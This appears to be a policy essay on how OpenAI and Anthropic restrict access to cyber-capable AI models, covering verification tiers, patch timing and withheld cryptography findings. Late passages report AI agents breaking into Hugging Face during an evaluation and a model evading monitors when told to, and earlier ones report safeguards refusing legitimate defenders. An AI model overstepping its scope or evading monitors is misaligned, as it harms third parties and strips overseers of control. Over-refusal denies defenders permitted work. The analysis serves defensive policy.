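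Individuals have to show Anthropic a government identity document, and OpenAI requires them to sign in with a physical security key. Organisations need more evidence for the higher tiers. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team has to document the company's security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and prove its skills with certificates or past work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data in all its tiers.

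Both companies also control accounts after approval. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that the extra permissions are off until an administrator turns them on for particular people or projects, and that GPT-6 Cyber normally accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered. Anthropic generally requires customers to let it keep records of their use to look for misuse. This may put off some of the organisations it most wants to reach, because the records can include private code and unfixed flaws.

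In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to verify many defenders with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. By December, Anthropic was in some ways the more permissive of the two. An independent researcher with Defense Access can now use Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aims to decide on such applications within two days. A researcher with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model, only for organisations with Daybreak Red.

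OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed as having "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that only a small group of trusted testers would get the strongest of those abilities. In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026). Anthropic widened access as its trust in its safeguards grew, and moved its original Glasswing partners into the Specialized tier.

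### Which abilities to restrict

| Ability | How it helps defenders | How it helps attackers | Suggested restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing fixes | Shortens the wait for a patch | Very little | None |
| Checking whether a system has a patch | Finds machines that staff missed | Finds targets | Proof of control over the system |
| Finding flaws | Lets maintainers fix them first | Supplies zero-days | Early access for maintainers, then general release |
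| Building exploits from published patches | Proves that a flaw is real or a fix works | Opens every unpatched machine to attack | Verified users only, with no fixed end date |

Restrictions on who may use a model to find flaws are hard to enforce. Anthropic lets all its customers search their own source code for vulnerabilities, but anyone can download an open-source project, and the code alone doesn't show whether the person submitting it is a maintainer or an attacker. Anthropic also acknowledged that by May many publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws. Giving maintainers a few months' head start makes more sense for this ability, because they can use the time to work through old flaws.

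Waiting does much less to reduce the danger from published patches, because new ones keep coming out. Suppose a server needs one new security fix a week, and owners install fixes with a half-life of 100 days. Fixes go uninstalled for an average of 144 days, so the average server lacks about 21 of them at any time. If a company blocked exploit building for six months and then allowed it, attackers would still find about 21 open flaws per server, because new fixes would have come out as owners installed the old ones.

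Software that updates itself within days would be missing less than one fix on average, so its users have far less need for a restriction on using models to build exploits. On industrial controllers that owners never update, missing fixes accumulate for as long as the device is in service. The restriction therefore remains useful until owners patch much faster or attackers get a comparable model elsewhere.

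The benefit of restricting access can be large in the meantime. If machines are patched with a half-life of 100 days, delaying an exploit by 50 days cuts exposure over the first 90 days by almost two-thirds. Restricting access would achieve only part of that reduction, because skilled attackers can write some exploits themselves. It protects most against flaws that are hard to exploit, like the one in Fortinet's devices.

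### When defenders need an exploit

The two PHP2Shell flaws went unfixed for two years because nobody had a working exploit. Maintainers, such as those of OpenSSL, can also confirm a report faster if it includes an exploit. A rule that blocked all exploit writing would leave some maintainers with reports they don't have time to verify.

Owners can also use exploits to test whether a patch has worked. Running an exploit on a test copy is more reliable than comparing version numbers, which can wrongly suggest that a machine is vulnerable or that it is patched.

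Strict safeguards make defensive work harder. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block permitted work even for approved users. It aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but reviews are taking longer because of high demand. A federal agency with three days to fix a flaw cannot wait until the patch comes out to apply, so defenders need approval well before an emergency.

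Many owners would need only the result of a test, so a service could run an exploit against a customer's server and report whether it worked, without giving anyone the code. It would first have to check that the customer controls the server, for example by asking them to place a particular file on it, as some certificate authorities do. Without that check, attackers could use the service to find targets.

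Anthropic has begun to offer other tools on this principle. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 for anything else, and a person has to approve each patch.

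### Differential access and the slowest patchers

Ee and Kraprayoon introduced the term "differential access" in 2025 for shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. They stress that this requires both keeping dangerous abilities from attackers and getting useful abilities to defenders, along with the staff and money to use them.

The first users are rarely those who most need this help. Anthropic chose mainly large American companies for Glasswing, not the hospitals, utilities and ports that Ee and Kraprayoon worry about most. They argue that these organisations have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce. Cheap AI attacks would remove that protection. Many makers of equipment that is slow to be patched are also outside the United States, including MikroTik in Latvia and Danfoss in Denmark.

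A company deciding whom to help first can start with the suppliers that reach the most customers, such as cloud providers and firms that manage security for others, or with the services whose failure would do the most harm, such as water and electricity. Starting with suppliers suits software that they can update centrally. For industrial controllers, it makes more sense to start with the services that use them, because somebody has to visit the plant, divide up its network or replace the equipment.

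Small organisations may also struggle to meet the conditions for access. From December 15, 2026, even Anthropic's lowest tier will require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer allow long-lived access keys. These precautions are sensible, but a rural water utility without security staff may be unable to set them up. It would probably benefit more from using a security firm that already has access. Anthropic allows such firms to serve customers if they get separate approval for the service. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from using their access to serve customers, but runs a partner programme for security companies. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, OpenAI concedes that too many defenders still lack its best models.

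Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, critical infrastructure operators, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers. Credits pay for scanning and drafting fixes, but maintainers must still accept the fixes and users must install them. In Patch the Planet, an OpenAI project in which experts check the findings and help write patches, AI-assisted searches of 41 open-source projects had produced 858 findings and 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143.

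In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly expects that models that find flaws will help defenders only if combined with trusted access, quick decisions about what to fix first, and an effective way to carry out the repairs. It wants Congress to fund this work for small businesses and local utilities. At a half-life of 100 days, 29% of machines would still be unpatched when OpenAI's six months ended, even if every patch had been ready on the first day.

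### A small group or many verified defenders

In May, Anthropic argued for limiting Mythos Preview to a small group until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It warned that if a company released a comparable model without such safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. It also argued that restricting access to those who maintain the most important software would give them an "asymmetric advantage". Anthropic always meant to widen access later.

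OpenAI accepts that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks but believes that "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders is crucial". It expects attackers to use AI on a large scale soon and wants trusted defenders everywhere to have it first. On this view, hospitals and banks lose time to prepare while they wait for approval.

Approving more organisations raises the risk of misuse. As a rough calculation, suppose each approved organisation has a 0.5% chance per year that an employee misuses the model or an outsider steals an account. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 22%. With 2,000, it is almost certain, and the company should expect about ten cases. The real rate is unknown, but a company running a broad programme has to assume that some attackers will get in, and the programme's safety depends on noticing them quickly.

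The choice becomes easier if the company decides separately for each ability. It could help everyone write fixes, help thousands of verified defenders analyze malicious software, and help only a few hundred testing teams build exploits for live systems. Both companies' tiers already work roughly like this. They work least well for ordinary security teams, which may need an exploit a few times a year but don't have the certificates or full-time testers to qualify for the top tier.

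### Where gates fail

Identity checks are better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. A real security company can employ a dishonest tester, and criminals can steal an approved user's account. Anthropic considers whether a foreign government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic can close an account if it discovers misuse, but the attacker keeps any exploit the model has already written.

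Safeguards can also fail with ordinary users. The Center for Strategic and International Studies says the limits on closed models can fail and are vulnerable to new methods of attack. Companies are making them stronger. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resists manipulation much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as high risk. In the same tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try.

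Checking users does not stop a model from overstepping its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly and now monitors Astra for such behaviour whenever customers let it use tools. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained its newest hacking model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Approved defenders still have to limit which systems the model can reach, because a mistake during a test could damage a live network.

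Restricting access to a hacking ability stops protecting people once attackers can download an open-weight model that has it. GLM-5.3 has already passed that point for some Firefox fixes, but open-weight models tested in 2026 were still far behind at writing exploits that take full control. Companies should therefore review their restrictions one ability at a time. Once an open-weight model can reliably exploit a certain kind of flaw, refusing to help defenders test for it only slows them down.

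### Withholding findings

A company can also restrict access to what it has discovered, regardless of who may use the model. This matters most in cryptography, where a weakness may lie in a method that thousands of products share. The maintainer of a single program can fix a flaw in private. If a widely used encryption method is weak, the makers of all those products have to replace it, and their customers then have to install the new version. As the Debian bug showed, many owners take months to replace a weak key even when they can get a new one immediately.

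In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency also wanted any further research to be done by a small team working with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate danger to the public.

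On December 5 the two companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had limited who could see the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping users develop new attacks of this kind, but they did not announce a pause. The safeguards support the limits on access, because withholding the findings would do little good if customers could ask the same model to rediscover them.

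The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that disclosure should be careful but the research should not slow down, because nobody can count on such discoveries staying within one country or a few companies. Groups that use similar models tend to find the same weaknesses, so the spread of these models supports this argument.

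Secrecy also delays repairs if the people who must make them don't know anything is wrong. The companies could name the affected method and recommend a replacement while keeping the attack private. That would show other researchers where to look, so someone else would find the attack sooner. But product makers could start replacing the method, and replacing it in routers and industrial equipment may take years.
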